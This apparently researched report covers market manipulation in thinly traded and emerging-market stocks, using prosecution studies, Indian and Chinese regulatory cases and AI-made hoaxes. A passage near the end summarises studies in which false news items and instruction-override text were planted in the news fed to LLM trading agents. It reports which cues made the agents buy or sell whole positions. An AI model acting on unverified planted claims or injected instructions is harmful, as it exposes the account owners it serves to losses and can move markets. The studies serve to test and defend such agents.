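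The two findings are compatible because Comerton-Forde and Putniņš left out the over-the-counter markets, where most of Aggarwal and Wu's cases occurred. Even the thinnest fifth of stocks on an exchange are more liquid than penny stocks, and a pump-and-dump in a penny stock doesn't depend on fund managers or index membership.

The two studies conflict more on volatility. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimate that, other things equal, a 20 per cent rise in a stock's own volatility lowers the probability of manipulation by 9 per cent, perhaps because volatile stocks set off alerts or move against the manipulator. Aggarwal and Wu's manipulated stocks were more volatile than their peers even before the schemes began. The studies may differ because they cover different types of scheme. The SEC may also have been more likely to notice schemes in volatile stocks, which is the kind of bias the correction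 is meant to remove.

All 184 instances came from just eight legal cases. To check the model, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš left out each case in turn, estimated the model again and tested it on the omitted instances. It ranked a prosecuted instance above an ordinary closing price about 90 per cent of the time. The model is therefore good at spotting schemes that resemble prosecuted ones, but nobody can run the same check on schemes that stayed hidden.

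They also estimate that a 1 per cent increase in a government regulator's budget per stock cuts closing-price manipulation by 2 per cent and raises the rate of prosecution by 1.5 per cent. If that holds elsewhere, markets with poorly funded regulators will have more manipulation and fewer prosecutions.

### Manipulation without prosecutions

*Unchecked Intermediaries* (Khwaja and Mian, 2004) uses the daily trades of every broker in every stock on the Karachi Stock Exchange, Pakistan's main exchange at the time, from December 1998 to August 2001. With these records, which cover 147 brokers and 648 stocks, Khwaja and Mian could look for manipulation without waiting for a regulator to find it.

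The records do not show whose money a broker was trading, so Khwaja and Mian inferred it from the pattern of his trades. A broker who serves many clients will usually both buy and sell a stock on the same day, in different amounts. One who only buys, only sells, or buys and sells the same number of shares that day is more likely to be trading on his own account. The more often a broker traded like this in a stock, the more he earned from it. Brokers who always did so had annual returns 48 percentage points higher than those who never did if they paid for their shares in full, and 89 points higher if they put up only a fifth of the money.

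Inside information or payment for acting as a market maker could also produce such profits. The timing of the trades is stronger evidence of manipulation. When brokers trading for themselves dealt mostly with one another, prices averaged about 95 per cent of their normal level, and the stocks beat the market by 0.56 per cent in the week after such a spell ended. When the brokers had left and outside investors dealt with one another, prices averaged 106 per cent of normal, and the stocks trailed the market by 0.64 per cent in the week after that spell ended. Someone with good news about a company would buy and hold its shares, but these brokers passed shares back and forth, which makes sense mainly as a way to attract people who chase rising prices.

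Khwaja and Mian estimate that manipulation cost outside investors about $100 million a year, roughly 1 per cent of the market's value of some $10 billion in 2002. The estimate is rough because they assume that brokers earned 50 per cent a year on their own trades and that all of that return came from manipulation.

Karachi was an emerging market but, by one common measure, not a thin one. Shares worth 88 per cent of the market's total value changed hands in a year, compared with 65 per cent in New York. Twenty-five stocks made up 85 per cent of trading, but the brokers' advantage was at least as large in the hundred companies of the main index as in the smaller ones. Weak supervision therefore looks like a better explanation for that advantage than thin trading. Brokers held most of the seats on the exchange's board, and Khwaja and Mian report that the authorities had hardly ever prosecuted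 one for improper conduct, so a count of prosecutions would have shown almost no misconduct there.

*Corporate Actions and the Manipulation of Retail Investors in China* uses account records from the Shanghai exchange to study share splits, which change the number of a company's shares but not the company's value. After suspicious splits, prices rose temporarily, then fell below their starting level. Small investors bought shares from more sophisticated ones, who had bought before the announcement. Evidence for India from outside the enforcement record is thinner. Khwaja and Mian cite a 1999 case study that reports accusations of brokers working with company owners to rig share prices, but accusations are much weaker evidence than trading records.

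### The stock pools of the 1920s

Authorities can also exaggerate manipulation. In the late 1920s, groups of traders in New York formed stock pools, agreements under which one manager traded a chosen stock for the group. A Senate inquiry in the early 1930s concluded that these were attempts to manipulate prices, and the pools are the main reason the United States has its present laws against manipulation. Jiang, Mahoney and Mei (2004), in *Market Manipulation: A Comprehensive Study of Stock Pools*, collected daily prices and trading volumes for 55 of the 107 stocks the Senate had named and compared each with other companies in its industry.

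The pool stocks were about as large as their peers but easier to trade: before the pools formed, they went without a trade on 6.2 per cent of days, against 18.7 per cent for the comparison companies. During the pools, their trading and prices rose slightly more on average than those of their peers. If the pools had pushed prices to artificial heights, these stocks should have fallen unusually hard in the crash of 1929 and the Depression. As a group, they lagged behind their industries over the next decade, but the entire gap came from companies that had been offering new shares to existing shareholders when the pool formed. The others performed almost exactly like their peers.

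Jiang, Mahoney and Mei conclude that the pools mostly traded on good information and that the evidence shows no harm to public investors. At least 12 of the 55 pools included an officer or director of the company. People who sold to such a pool may well have lost money, but through insider dealing rather than a distorted price. Averages over 55 stocks could hide a few real manipulations, and the study leaves out nearly half of the stocks on the Senate's list. Even so, the most famous manipulators in American history seem to have done little damage in a market that was large and liquid for its time.

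### Two Indian orders of 2026

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, issued two orders about small stocks in 2026. One, dated 22 May, accompanies the Metropolitan Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI Directions in the matter of trading in certain scrips* (2026). In it, SEBI alleged that seven members of one family bought shares, praised the companies on X, Telegram and WhatsApp, and sold as the price rose. The alleged scheme covered 82 securities between December 2023 and January 2026, most of them on the exchanges' platforms for small and medium-sized companies. SEBI put the gains at ₹20.25 crore (202.5 million rupees, or a little over $2 million), which is less than $30,000 per security.

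Their reach was modest. The two X accounts together had about 54,000 followers, and the father had set up more than 50 WhatsApp groups under one name. A typical trade was small. In September 2024 one daughter bought 1,500 shares of Kalyani Cast-Tech at an average of ₹421 on her brother's instructions. Her brother posted about the company five times in the following days. On 16 September he told her to sell, and that afternoon he sent good news about the company to a Telegram channel with about 5,000 subscribers. She sold a week later at ₹525, for a profit of about ₹157,000.

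Daily price limits, which cap how far many shares on Indian exchanges can rise in one day, also played a part. In January 2024, just after a son bought shares in another small company, the father told him to post about it at once so that the price would hit its limit four or five days in a row. The post went out that evening, and the share rose by the 5 per cent limit the next day.

In a 2023 chat, one son warned his father that SEBI was pursuing accounts with fewer than 500 followers and advised him to drop words like "sureshot". SEBI issued its interim order before the family could respond, and on 31 July it told the exchanges to lift the trading ban on all seven.

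This method did not depend on AI. The chats that SEBI quotes show people drafting posts, adding a target price in large red type and passing messages from group to group. SEBI's *Final Order in the matter of Stock Recommendations using Social Media Channel* concerns a Telegram scheme against which it first acted in January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT. Outlook Business's *Sebi levies ₹2.8 Cr Fine on 18 Entities* describes another case, in which connected parties first traded a thin stock among themselves to create volume, much as the Karachi brokers had, and then circulated tips on Telegram. AI could have saved these people labour, and perhaps let them run more groups in more languages.

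SEBI's *Interim Order in the matter of RRP Semiconductor Limited*, issued on 10 April 2026, concerns a far larger price rise. According to Outlook Money's *Sebi Bans 39 Entities In RRP Semiconductor Case*, the share price rose about 725-fold, from ₹15 in April 2024 to ₹10,887 at the end of October 2025, while the company's earnings got worse. SEBI barred 39 parties from the market, including three "promoters" (the Indian term for founders or controlling owners). It alleged that the parties had coordinated their trading, moved shares outside the exchange and transferred money among themselves.

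SEBI impounded nearly ₹2 crore in alleged gains, about a tenth of the gains it attributed to the family that ran the tips ring. So small a gain from a 725-fold price rise is consistent with few shares trading at the higher prices, although the figure is interim and may grow. The alleged coordination did not require AI either. According to a summary of the interim order, the company operated as G D Trading and Agencies until June 2024. Its new name may have attracted buyers enthusiastic about AI chips, though this is a guess.

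### Could detection explain the tilt?

Manipulation is easier to detect in thin stocks. A buyer who accounts for half of a day's trading stands out, while the same purchase in a large company is hard to spot among thousands of others. A 725-fold price rise while earnings fall is also easy to find without sophisticated software. Promoters of small stocks have to advertise, and SEBI's staff found the tips ring through routine monitoring of social media. In court, a false press release is easier to prove than the intention behind a series of ordinary-looking trades. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš note that regulators often need recorded calls or emails to prove intent, and sometimes only warn the trader.

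Uneven detection could explain the whole tilt in the American figures. Over-the-counter cases outnumbered those on the main markets by 68 to 24, but the true numbers would be about equal if the SEC was about three times as likely to catch an over-the-counter scheme. A threefold difference is easy to believe when there are some 300 hidden instances for every prosecuted one on the exchanges, so the case count is weak evidence that more manipulation happens in thin stocks.

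The Bulletin Board handled $100–200 million of trading a day around 2001, against tens of billions on the New York exchange, which had three cases. Per dollar traded, the over-the-counter market had thousands of times as many cases. Detection rates would have to differ by the same factor to explain that gap, which seems unlikely. An investor who put $1,000 into an over-the-counter stock was therefore probably more exposed to manipulation than one who put it into a large company, even if the number of schemes was similar.

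The record may also understate manipulation in thin stocks. A regulator with limited staff may not pursue a scheme that earned $20,000, and price records for the smallest companies are often missing. Aggarwal and Wu found data for only 78 stocks from their 142 cases.

Researchers can avoid relying on regulators' choice of cases by studying schemes that organisers announce in public. *Cryptocurrency Pump and Dump Schemes* does this on the grounds that SEC cases may not be representative and that crypto groups recruit openly on social media. But this method misses schemes organised in private.

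Changes in the number of cases over time are as hard to interpret as differences between markets. Aggarwal and Wu counted one case in 1994 and 30 in 2001, but could not tell whether manipulation had increased or the SEC had become more active. A jump in small-stock cases after the spread of AI tools would be ambiguous for the same reason, particularly if regulators were using AI to search for them.

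## How false or AI-made news gets into a price

A false story moves a price only if traders see it, believe it and trade on it. The price then stays wrong until enough people learn the truth and trade on that instead. AI has made such stories very cheap to produce, but it helps manipulators less with the later steps, which depend more on the target's size and visibility.

### From invention to correction

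*Synthetic Market Abuse*, a law article about India by Kewlani and Sisodia, puts the cost of a minute of convincing synthetic video at a few euros, down from thousands. The manipulator still has to pick a story that outsiders cannot easily check. Research described by University of Colorado Boulder (2025) found that writers of fake financial news prefer companies that have complicated accounts and disclose little about expected earnings. These writers publish more in the days before quarterly results, when investors are paying attention. Small companies that no analyst covers are often opaque in this way. A language model probably helps a manipulator most with these companies, because it can imitate the vocabulary of their filings for someone who does not understand the business.

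Finding readers is harder than producing text. Few people follow a thinly traded stock, so a promoter has to bring an audience. In November 2023, a Chinese investor published 17 AI-written articles about a producer of soda ash, a raw material for glass. By the day after publication, their combined readership was 8,794, according to *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

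Readers are bad at recognising false stories. *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* examines promotional articles on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish their own analysis of stocks. It reports no sign that commenters could tell fake articles from legitimate ones, and the site's editors did only a little better. Analysts and journalists who doubt a story about a famous company can telephone the company to check, but readers of a story about a company that nobody covers may have nothing to compare it with except the company's own website.

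Correcting a price moved by false news requires someone who knows the truth, a channel that investors trust and traders willing to bet on the truth. The longer this takes, the more a manipulator can sell. Suppose a denial arrives after 20 minutes and the manipulator can sell a tenth of normal trading volume in the meantime. In stock A from the earlier example, which trades $200,000 a day, that is about $1,000 of shares. In stock B, which trades $200 million a day, it is about $1 million. If nobody refutes the story for six months, the manipulator can sell some $2.5 million of stock A at the same pace.

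An exciting story raises trading volume, so all three figures are probably too low. But the comparison suggests that sudden hoaxes are most profitable in heavily traded markets or through a linked contract, while thinly traded stocks suit slow promotion that nobody bothers to refute.

### Two hoaxes in May 2023

The two best-known cases of AI-made material coinciding with a price fall happened two days apart, and both were sudden.

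On the morning of Monday 22 May 2023, a fake picture of black smoke beside what looked like the Pentagon appeared on Facebook. Twitter accounts with millions of followers shared it, including those of the Russian state broadcaster RT and the financial site ZeroHedge. Just after 10 a.m., the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, was down about 0.3 per cent (Los Angeles Times, *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral*, 2023). US government bonds and gold, which investors often buy when they are afraid, briefly rose (Marcelo, *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market*, 2023).

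The index was positive again by 10:11, according to Anadolu Agency's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023). It seems to have recovered before the local fire department's denial on Twitter, which the fact-checker Tom Kertscher puts at just before 10:30. A researcher at Bellingcat, a group that investigates online images, had pointed out that the fence merged into the crowd barriers and that no other witnesses had posted anything. With so many people watching the index, traders did not have to wait for an official correction.

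The widely repeated figure of $500 billion for this event is wrong. WSB-TV (2023) carried a tweet that described it as the size of the swing, and The Regulatory Review reports it as losses. A fall of 0.3 per cent would equal $500 billion only if the companies in the index were worth about $167 trillion, more than four times their actual value.

On 24 May 2023, shares of iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company listed in Shenzhen, fell by more than 9 per cent during the day and closed down 4.26 per cent. Investors and the company blamed an article alleging that iFlytek illegally collected user data for AI research, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese artificial intelligence firm iFlytek blames chatbot-generated article*. Caixin's *Iflytek Stock Plunges After Chatbot Cries Foul* (2023) reports that the text was a chatbot's answer to a user's request to "write a warning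 of major risks for Iflytek", and that it spread as a screenshot.

| | Pentagon image | iFlytek article |
|---|---|---|
| What fell | An index of 500 large US companies | One Chinese share |
| Largest fall | About 0.3% | More than 9% |
| Recovery | Complete within minutes | About half by the close; still some 4% down two days later |

The table compares one company's share with an index of 500 shares, so it doesn't show that emerging markets are about 30 times more vulnerable to AI-made news. A rumour about one company affects that company's share in full, while an index averages all 500, so the two falls would differ greatly even within one country. iFlytek was also a large company with a wide following, not a thin stock. Its price had risen more than 70 per cent since January. *China AI Stocks Tumble in Shanghai, Shenzhen on Bubble Warning* (Zhang, 2023) reports that it fell by the 10 per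 cent daily limit on 10 April after a state-affiliated newspaper warned of a bubble in AI shares.

The iFlytek story was also easy to believe. In 2021 the main app stores removed one of the company's apps for breaking privacy rules, and its share price fell sharply, according to the OECD's *iFlytek AI Input Method App Removed for Privacy Violations, Causing Stock Crash* (2021). Some people who sold in 2023 may have been reacting to a real weakness that the false article brought to mind. That would explain why the price did not fully recover after the company's denial.

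The cause of the price move is uncertain in the American case too. Snopes (2023), a fact-checking site, says only that the image "may have caused" the dip, and a move of 0.3 per cent within a morning is ordinary. Investors were also worried that day that the US government might default on its debt. Both events became famous because a price moved, so they don't show how many hoaxes had no effect on prices. It is also unclear whether either was manipulation, since no evidence emerged that the people behind the hoaxes had traded.

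### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The soda-ash articles are a better example of manipulation because their author did trade. On 28 November 2023 he published four articles claiming that a boiler failure had stopped the plant for at least half a year, and two days later he published 13 more claiming that an earthquake had damaged it. He used an AI tool to write them from rumours circulating online. While the articles were spreading, he traded soda-ash futures, contracts to buy or sell the material at a later date, and made 85,000 yuan, about $12,000. In August 2026 the Sichuan branch of China's securities regulator confiscated the gain and fined him 400,000 yuan. If other costs are negligible, that penalty makes the scheme unprofitable on average only when the chance of punishment is above 17.5 per cent.

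The articles probably did not move the futures price much. They were read fewer than 9,000 times, a small audience for a national commodity market, and the 85,000 yuan may have come more from ordinary price movements. At least one reader used the Shenzhen exchange's public question-and-answer site to ask the company about the story, and another reported the author to the regulator. An official channel where companies must answer small investors in public is a partial substitute for analysts, but many small markets do not have one.

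Other Chinese cases involve no trading. In May 2026 an internet user in Sichuan used a language model to write an article of about 3,000 characters containing invented claims about stamp duty and same-day trading of shares. According to 新华网's *网民滥用AI编造股市谣言被处罚* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, the motive was income from web traffic. Falsehoods produced for clicks can distort prices even when nobody intends it, and a trader who spots one early can profit from it without having written it.

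On 20 November 2026 the regulator and the police published four more rumour cases, one involving AI-generated content. The journalist 崔 (2026), in *AI生成、顺手一转被追责？*, reports that some of those punished had only uploaded or forwarded a claim without checking it.

India's best-documented examples are deepfakes of famous businessmen. One showed the head of the National Stock Exchange recommending particular shares. Another showed Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of the conglomerate Reliance Industries, promoting a fake investment scheme. Kewlani and Sisodia treat both as market abuse, but the Ambani video is investment fraud, not market manipulation. The video of the exchange's head could have been part of a pump-and-dump, but they don't measure its effect on any share price.

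The closest case to a classic manipulation of a small stock comes from Britain. In 2026 a London man admitted forging documents and identities, with guidance from ChatGPT, to promote a fictitious £154 million takeover of Touchstone Exploration, which is listed on AIM, London's market for smaller companies. He held shares worth nearly £70,000 and hoped to double their value, according to Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026). Even if the price had doubled, he would have made at most £70,000, and less once his own selling pushed the price down. AI should make small schemes like this more attractive by making deception easier, but this one happened in a rich country with an experienced regulator.

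Most of these cases come from China, where the authorities publicise penalties for spreading rumours as a warning to others, and none comes from Africa or Latin America. The list is therefore a poor guide to where AI-made news does the most damage. None of the cases shows AI-made news moving the price of a thinly traded share in an emerging market.

### Paid articles and small companies

Evidence from before the spread of language models is much stronger, because researchers could compare many false stories with genuine ones. *Fake News* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2019) uses 171 articles by 20 writers about 47 listed US companies, most of them written to promote the companies' shares. An industry whistleblower had gone undercover among the paid writers, and the SEC investigated, so there is little doubt that the articles were fake.

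Abnormal trading volume, meaning trading above a stock's usual level, was more than 50 per cent higher in the three days after a fake article than after a genuine one on the same platform. Volatility specific to the company, rather than the whole market, rose by roughly 40 per cent more after fake articles. Both effects were concentrated in small companies with high retail ownership. A 10 per cent increase in retail ownership was associated with a 7 per cent larger volume response.

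The price results depend even more on size. For the smallest tenth of companies, the share price rose by an average of 8 per cent over the six months after a fake article. It then fell to 2.5 per cent below its starting level within a year of publication. Large companies showed no price effect. *Fake News in Financial Markets*, an earlier draft by Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, also reports that the effect was stronger for companies with less media coverage. A distortion that lasts for months gives a holder of thinly traded shares time to sell.

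But the 8 per cent rise reflects the whole campaign, not just the fake articles. Small companies tended to issue press releases and official filings at the same time as the articles, and Kogan and colleagues found signs that insiders had positioned themselves to profit. A language model could replace only the articles and the press releases.

*Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* uses the same SEC crackdown and reaches a milder conclusion. The fake articles drew more attention than legitimate ones but raised trading volume by less, and investors discounted them when pricing the shares. The two studies' volume results conflict, probably because they used different genuine articles for comparison. In both, readers could not pick out the fakes. If investors discounted them anyway, they may have been wary of the sort of company involved.

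In *The ripple effect*, Fedorova, Ledyaeva and Stepanov (2026) used machine learning to assemble a larger set of fake news from public sources, and found that negative fake news moves relatively illiquid stocks more. Price impact alone would produce this result, so investors in those stocks need not be easier to fool. Effects outside the smallest companies seem to be short. ESMA (2024), the European Union's securities regulator, found that overreactions to social media sentiment about EU shares typically last no more than a day.

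In the 2000s, promoters sent millions of unsolicited emails praising tiny stocks, and they did not need well-written articles to find buyers. *Spam Works*, by Frieder and Zittrain, describes how the emails solved the unravelling problem by attracting buyers whose orders kept the spammer's first sales from lowering the price. An investor who bought on the day of heaviest promotion and sold two days after it ended lost close to 5.5 per cent on average, before brokerage fees. For stocks with above-average promotion, a spammer who bought the day before the emails began and sold on the heaviest day gained 4.29 per cent before trading costs. The 2 per cent spread assumed for stock A would take almost half of that gain.

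Later work supports the finding that the emails moved trading. Hu, McInish and Zeng (2009) cite a study by Böhme and Holz of 111 stocks between November 2004 and February 2006, in which turnover rose with the number of spam messages. *On the effects of stock spam e-mails* reports effects on returns, volatility, spreads and volume. Thomas Renault found a similar pattern on Twitter. When messages about a small company spiked, its price jumped that day and fell back over the following week. The reversal was stronger when stock promoters had written the messages.

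### Software that trades on headlines

Programs are among the first to read a false headline. After the Pentagon hoax, a market commentator told the Associated Press that much trading is now done by algorithms that turn headlines into orders within milliseconds. Language models make this kind of trading available to people at home. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that by September 2026, customers of the US broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts in which an AI agent can trade.

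*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, October 2026) measured how easily such agents can be misled. The main agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024. It received price data and news about one of 15 US stocks and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. The researchers added a short false item to the news and counted a success whenever the decision or the number of shares changed. The study covered about 10,000 decisions. When the researchers reran the agent without a false item, none of 150 decisions changed, so chance does not explain the results.

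False information changed the agent's decision in 62 per cent of runs, while text that tried to override the agent's instructions succeeded in only 14 per cent. Two false items of about 30 words worked every time on all 15 stocks. One claimed that the chief executive was under arrest, and the other that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. When the researchers removed a credibility cue, such as a named source or the word "breaking", the same claim never worked.

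False reports suit a pump-and-dump because good news worked better than bad news. A false report that earnings had beaten expectations succeeded 71 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for a report that they had fallen short, partly because agents that owned no shares had nothing to sell.

Using a better model helped only in part. GPT-4o completely resisted some of the subtler methods, but false factual claims still succeeded 93 per cent of the time, and GPT-5, a reasoning model, did no better against them. When several agents debated as equals, the success rate was still 74 per cent, but it fell to 9 per cent when they reported to one decision-maker.

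The damage to each account could be large. A false item led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 in buying power. If the agent bought at a price that the hoax had raised by 5 per cent, and the price later fell all the way back, the owner would lose about $760 of that money.

The square-root law gives a rough estimate of how far those orders could move a price. A $16,000 purchase is 8 per cent of a day's trading in stock A and would raise its price by about 0.85 per cent. Raising stock B's price by the same percentage would take $64 million, or 4,000 deceived agents, which is less than 3 per cent of Robinhood's AI-enabled accounts. Such agents are likely to gather around popular stocks, so a false headline may reach 4,000 of them reading about stock B more easily than one reading about stock A.

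All 15 stocks in the experiment trade heavily, so how agents treat news about obscure companies is an open question. Agents that would otherwise have held were easier to sway (68 per cent on average) than those about to buy (48 per cent). If agents usually hold when they know little about a company, thin stocks would be among the more exposed. But a cautious owner or broker might exclude such stocks altogether.

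Wang and Saxena's other study, from September 2026, extended the work from single decisions to a whole market. Three newer models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, sold an entire position after one fake headline. They did the same after the fake press release that in 2000 cut the value of Emulex, a US technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. In a simulated market with 400 agents behaving like this, one headline caused a crash in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never started. Automatic halts and loss limits outside the model did prevent the crashes.

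Those crashes depend on how the simulation was set up. Each agent sold everything in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Real agents run on different models, check the news at different times and hold different shares. The single-agent result is more likely to hold in real markets, because it requires only that an agent read an unverified post. How much the price moves depends on how many agents hold the same stock and act at once, which nobody outside the brokers can observe.

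### What better fakes add to crude ones

Many hoaxes that moved prices were simple. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted one sentence about explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value within three minutes. In another case the SEC accused a man of causing investors more than $1.5 million in losses by tweeting false rumours about two companies from accounts that mimicked well-known research firms. Both hoaxes were easy to write but depended on someone else's credibility. A source also mattered to the trading agents, which ignored a claim without one and acted on the same claim when it had one.

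AI therefore adds little to a sudden hoax except convincing pictures and voices, but it should add more to slow promotion. The paid articles that Kogan and colleagues studied had an authoritative tone and a clear structure, and promoters had to hire 20 people to write them. A language model can produce that style on demand and in far greater volume than freelancers could. Only the smallest stocks responded to those articles.

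The best evidence of the scale of AI-made deception comes from fraud. *Narrative Integrity Risk* (Beall, Blask and Reynolds, 2026) describes a Russian campaign that placed about 770 AI-generated Facebook advertisements in under a month. The advertisements used fabricated arrest pictures of prominent figures to lure people in Britain and the Czech Republic into cryptocurrency scams. Czech has only about 10 million speakers, so the campaign suggests that a small language no longer protects its speakers much. However, the campaign was not an attempt to move a share price. Claims that AI tailors messages to individual victims are plausible, but the evidence for them also comes from fraud.

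AI's command of local languages may matter less for market manipulation than for fraud, because a local broker or company insider could always write a convincing rumour. AI mostly helps foreigners, who still need a brokerage account in the target market. A local partner who could provide the account could usually write the rumour too.

A flood of fake news could also do harm without moving any price. *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023), the published version of the paid-articles study, found that after the SEC revealed the fraud, retail investors traded less on all news from these platforms, including true news. For small companies, volume fell by 23.5 per cent. In the 2019 version, reactions to articles in the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* did not change, so investors in a large US company could turn to sources they still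 trusted. Investors in a small company in a country with a weak financial press may have no such alternative. If they stop believing what they read about the company, its shares will trade less and become cheaper to manipulate.

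## Which investors are deceived, and who corrects the price

Most buyers in a pump-and-dump are retail investors, so the retail share of trading is a natural first measure of a market's exposure. However, the published figures count different things.

### What the retail shares count

The American trading figures in the table come from *Retail Trading Insights* (2025), by the exchange operator MEMX; from the trading firm Citadel Securities, as cited in Miller's *Retail Investors Take Charge* (2026); and from Bloomberg Intelligence, as cited in Shekhawat's *Market Rally Helps US Stock Turnover To Top $1T A Day* (2026). The ownership figure comes from Shah's *The American retail investor*. The Shanghai figure comes from the exchange's account records, which the study of Chinese share splits used. The last figure comes from the accounting firm RSM, which used World Economic Forum data.

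| Market | Retail share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | 30–37% | Shares traded (MEMX) |
| United States, March 2026 | Nearly 20% | Daily trading (Bloomberg Intelligence) |
| United States, June 2026 | About 35% | Volume in US-listed shares (Citadel Securities) |
| United States | Nearly 38% | Shares that households own directly |
| Shanghai, 2013–15 | 89% | Trading by private accounts |
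| India and China | Up to 50% | Trading (RSM) |

Ownership and trading are easy to confuse because two of the American figures are close. A family that keeps its shares for 20 years counts fully towards ownership but hardly at all towards trading.

Counting shares instead of dollars also raises the retail figure, since a 40-cent share then counts as much as a $400 one. MEMX reports that stocks priced below $1 make up 10 to 20 per cent of US share volume, and that retail investors do most of that trading. The choice of measure may explain part of the gap between the American estimates.

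The American and Chinese figures also seem to count trades differently. MEMX starts from the 34 per cent of volume that passes through wholesalers, the firms that execute most retail brokers' orders away from the exchanges. A professional firm usually takes the other side of those trades, so retail investors may do only about 17 per cent of all buying and selling. The Shanghai records appear to count both sides of each trade, which would make the true gap between the two markets wider than the table suggests. The Shanghai figure is also more than ten years old. RSM's range is lower, so either the Chinese share has fallen a long way since then or the World Economic Forum measures it differently.

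The level of retail trading varies across emerging markets. Retail investors do most of the trading in Vietnam, but institutions dominate on the Johannesburg exchange. In the United States, the investment bank Jefferies estimates that retail investors account for more than 20 per cent of trading overall and a higher share in stocks priced under $5, according to Sherwood News.

### Who joined pump-and-dumps in Germany

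The best evidence on who buys promoted shares comes from Germany, a rich country. Leuz, Meyer and colleagues (2017), in *Who Falls Prey to the Wolf of Wall Street?*, combined 470 promotion campaigns from 2002 to 2015 with the trades of about 113,000 randomly chosen clients of an online bank. They took some campaigns from the files of BaFin, the financial regulator, and found others by searching websites and forums for promotional messages and complaints, so the sample isn't limited to campaigns the regulator noticed.

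Leuz and colleagues counted clients as joining if they bought the share within 60 days of the start of the campaign. They could not see who had received a message. But the number of buyers jumped when a campaign began, although the price did not. There was no such jump in buyers for similar shares whose prices had risen just as fast without promotion.

Nearly 8 per cent of the clients joined at least one pump-and-dump, or about 2 per cent in any one year. The average stake was €6,449, about 11 per cent of the investor's portfolio, and the average return was 28 per cent below the market's. The typical promoted share lost about two-thirds of its value within 120 days, which means many investors limited their losses by selling early. More than a quarter of the purchases made money. If clients of other German online banks behaved similarly, the average campaign cost investors at least €1.45 million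 in total, although a few large campaigns raise that average.

Men, older clients and those with a high tolerance for risk were more likely to join, and wealthier clients were less likely, but personal traits such as these explained only 2 per cent of the variation in who joined. Adding portfolio contents, such as the proportion of penny stocks, raised this to 8.7 per cent, and adding past trading behaviour raised it to 12.7 per cent. People who joined traded often and had worse returns on their other investments.

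Some investors who joined the campaigns were probably not deceived. Day traders made up 5.2 per cent of those who joined but only 0.9 per cent of comparable investors who did not. Together with other short-term traders, they accounted for almost a fifth of the people who joined and 30 per cent of the investments. These traders sold faster and lost less than other participants, but they still lost money on average. Leuz and colleagues interpret their behaviour as gambling. When BaFin published warnings about 21 of the campaigns, purchases fell by about a quarter, almost entirely because ordinary investors stayed away. Frequent traders hardly reacted.

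A promoter can sell as easily to investors who are gambling as to those who believe the message. Where gamblers do most of the buying, AI that makes deception easier should matter less, because they would have bought on a crude message too. It could still help promoters persuade other investors. Leuz and colleagues scored the surviving promotional messages for professional style and references to financial data, and found that the more sophisticated ones drew more investors. The link may not be causal, since promoters with bigger budgets may have written better messages.

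Ordinary investors who had joined a pump-and-dump were 19 per cent more likely than similar investors to close their accounts or sell all their holdings afterwards. Those who remained in the market put less money into large companies and mutual funds. The damage reached shares that nobody had manipulated, as it did with the paid articles about US companies.

### An old trick in Shanghai and Shenzhen

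The warning signs of a misleading share split are often public. *Corporate Actions and the Manipulation of Retail Investors in China* covers 3,716 splits announced between 1999 and 2015 and classes about 21 per cent as suspicious, all by companies outside state ownership. These companies announced the split after a poor run in the share price, at an unusual time of year, around the date when influential shareholders became free to sell, or together with profits far larger than the cash coming in.

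In the month of a suspicious split, shares beat others of similar size by an average of 5.7 per cent, and they gained a further 3.3 per cent over the next three months. They then trailed those others by 11 per cent over the following 15 months. Among the smallest companies, the early gain reached 19 per cent.

The Shanghai records show that in the 60 trading days after the announcement, accounts of up to 5 million yuan, roughly $800,000 at the time, made net purchases equal to about four and a half days of normal trading. The typical buyer of shares with a suspicious split had a smaller and newer account than other investors, traded more and had done worse on other shares. Further evidence that small investors' buying drove the price is that companies with the digit 4 in their listing code, which many Chinese investors avoid as unlucky, showed no significant rise and fall in share price after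 a suspicious split.

Calling this manipulation requires inferring intent, since investors might misjudge splits without any help, but the circumstantial evidence is fairly strong. Messages about a company on a popular investors' forum nearly doubled in the two weeks before a suspicious split. Large off-exchange share sales, a common way for insiders to sell, were also more frequent around the announcement. The practice persisted even as it became familiar, with suspicious splits rising from less than 8 per cent of all splits in 2003 to nearly 40 per cent in 2015.

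Retail investors did 89 per cent of Shanghai's trading, but only 60 per cent came from small accounts. The other 29 per cent came from the larger accounts of wealthy private investors. Over the whole period from 1999, these larger accounts were among the sellers after suspicious splits, though the complete records for 2013 to 2015 show them as net buyers. So some of the people whom the exchange counts as retail were probably exploiting the others.

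### An experiment with AI-enhanced scams

None of these investors faced AI-written promotion. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI and Retail Investing Scams and Countermeasures* (2024) describes an online experiment that the team ran with the Ontario Securities Commission. Each of 2,010 Canadian adults had to invest all of a simulated $10,000 among six opportunities on a mock social media feed, three of them legitimate and three scams. Part of the participants' pay depended on how their investments performed.

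The researchers divided the participants at random into four groups:

| Group | People | Average put into scams |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional scams | 480 | $4,361 |
| AI-enhanced scams | 530 | $5,328 |
| AI-enhanced scams after a lesson on warning signs | 511 | $4,771 |
| AI-enhanced scams with warning labels | 489 | $3,682 |

People put 22 per cent more into the AI-enhanced scams than into the conventional ones. Someone who knew nothing and divided the money equally would have put $5,000 into the scams. Participants did somewhat better than that against the conventional scams and slightly worse against the AI-enhanced ones.

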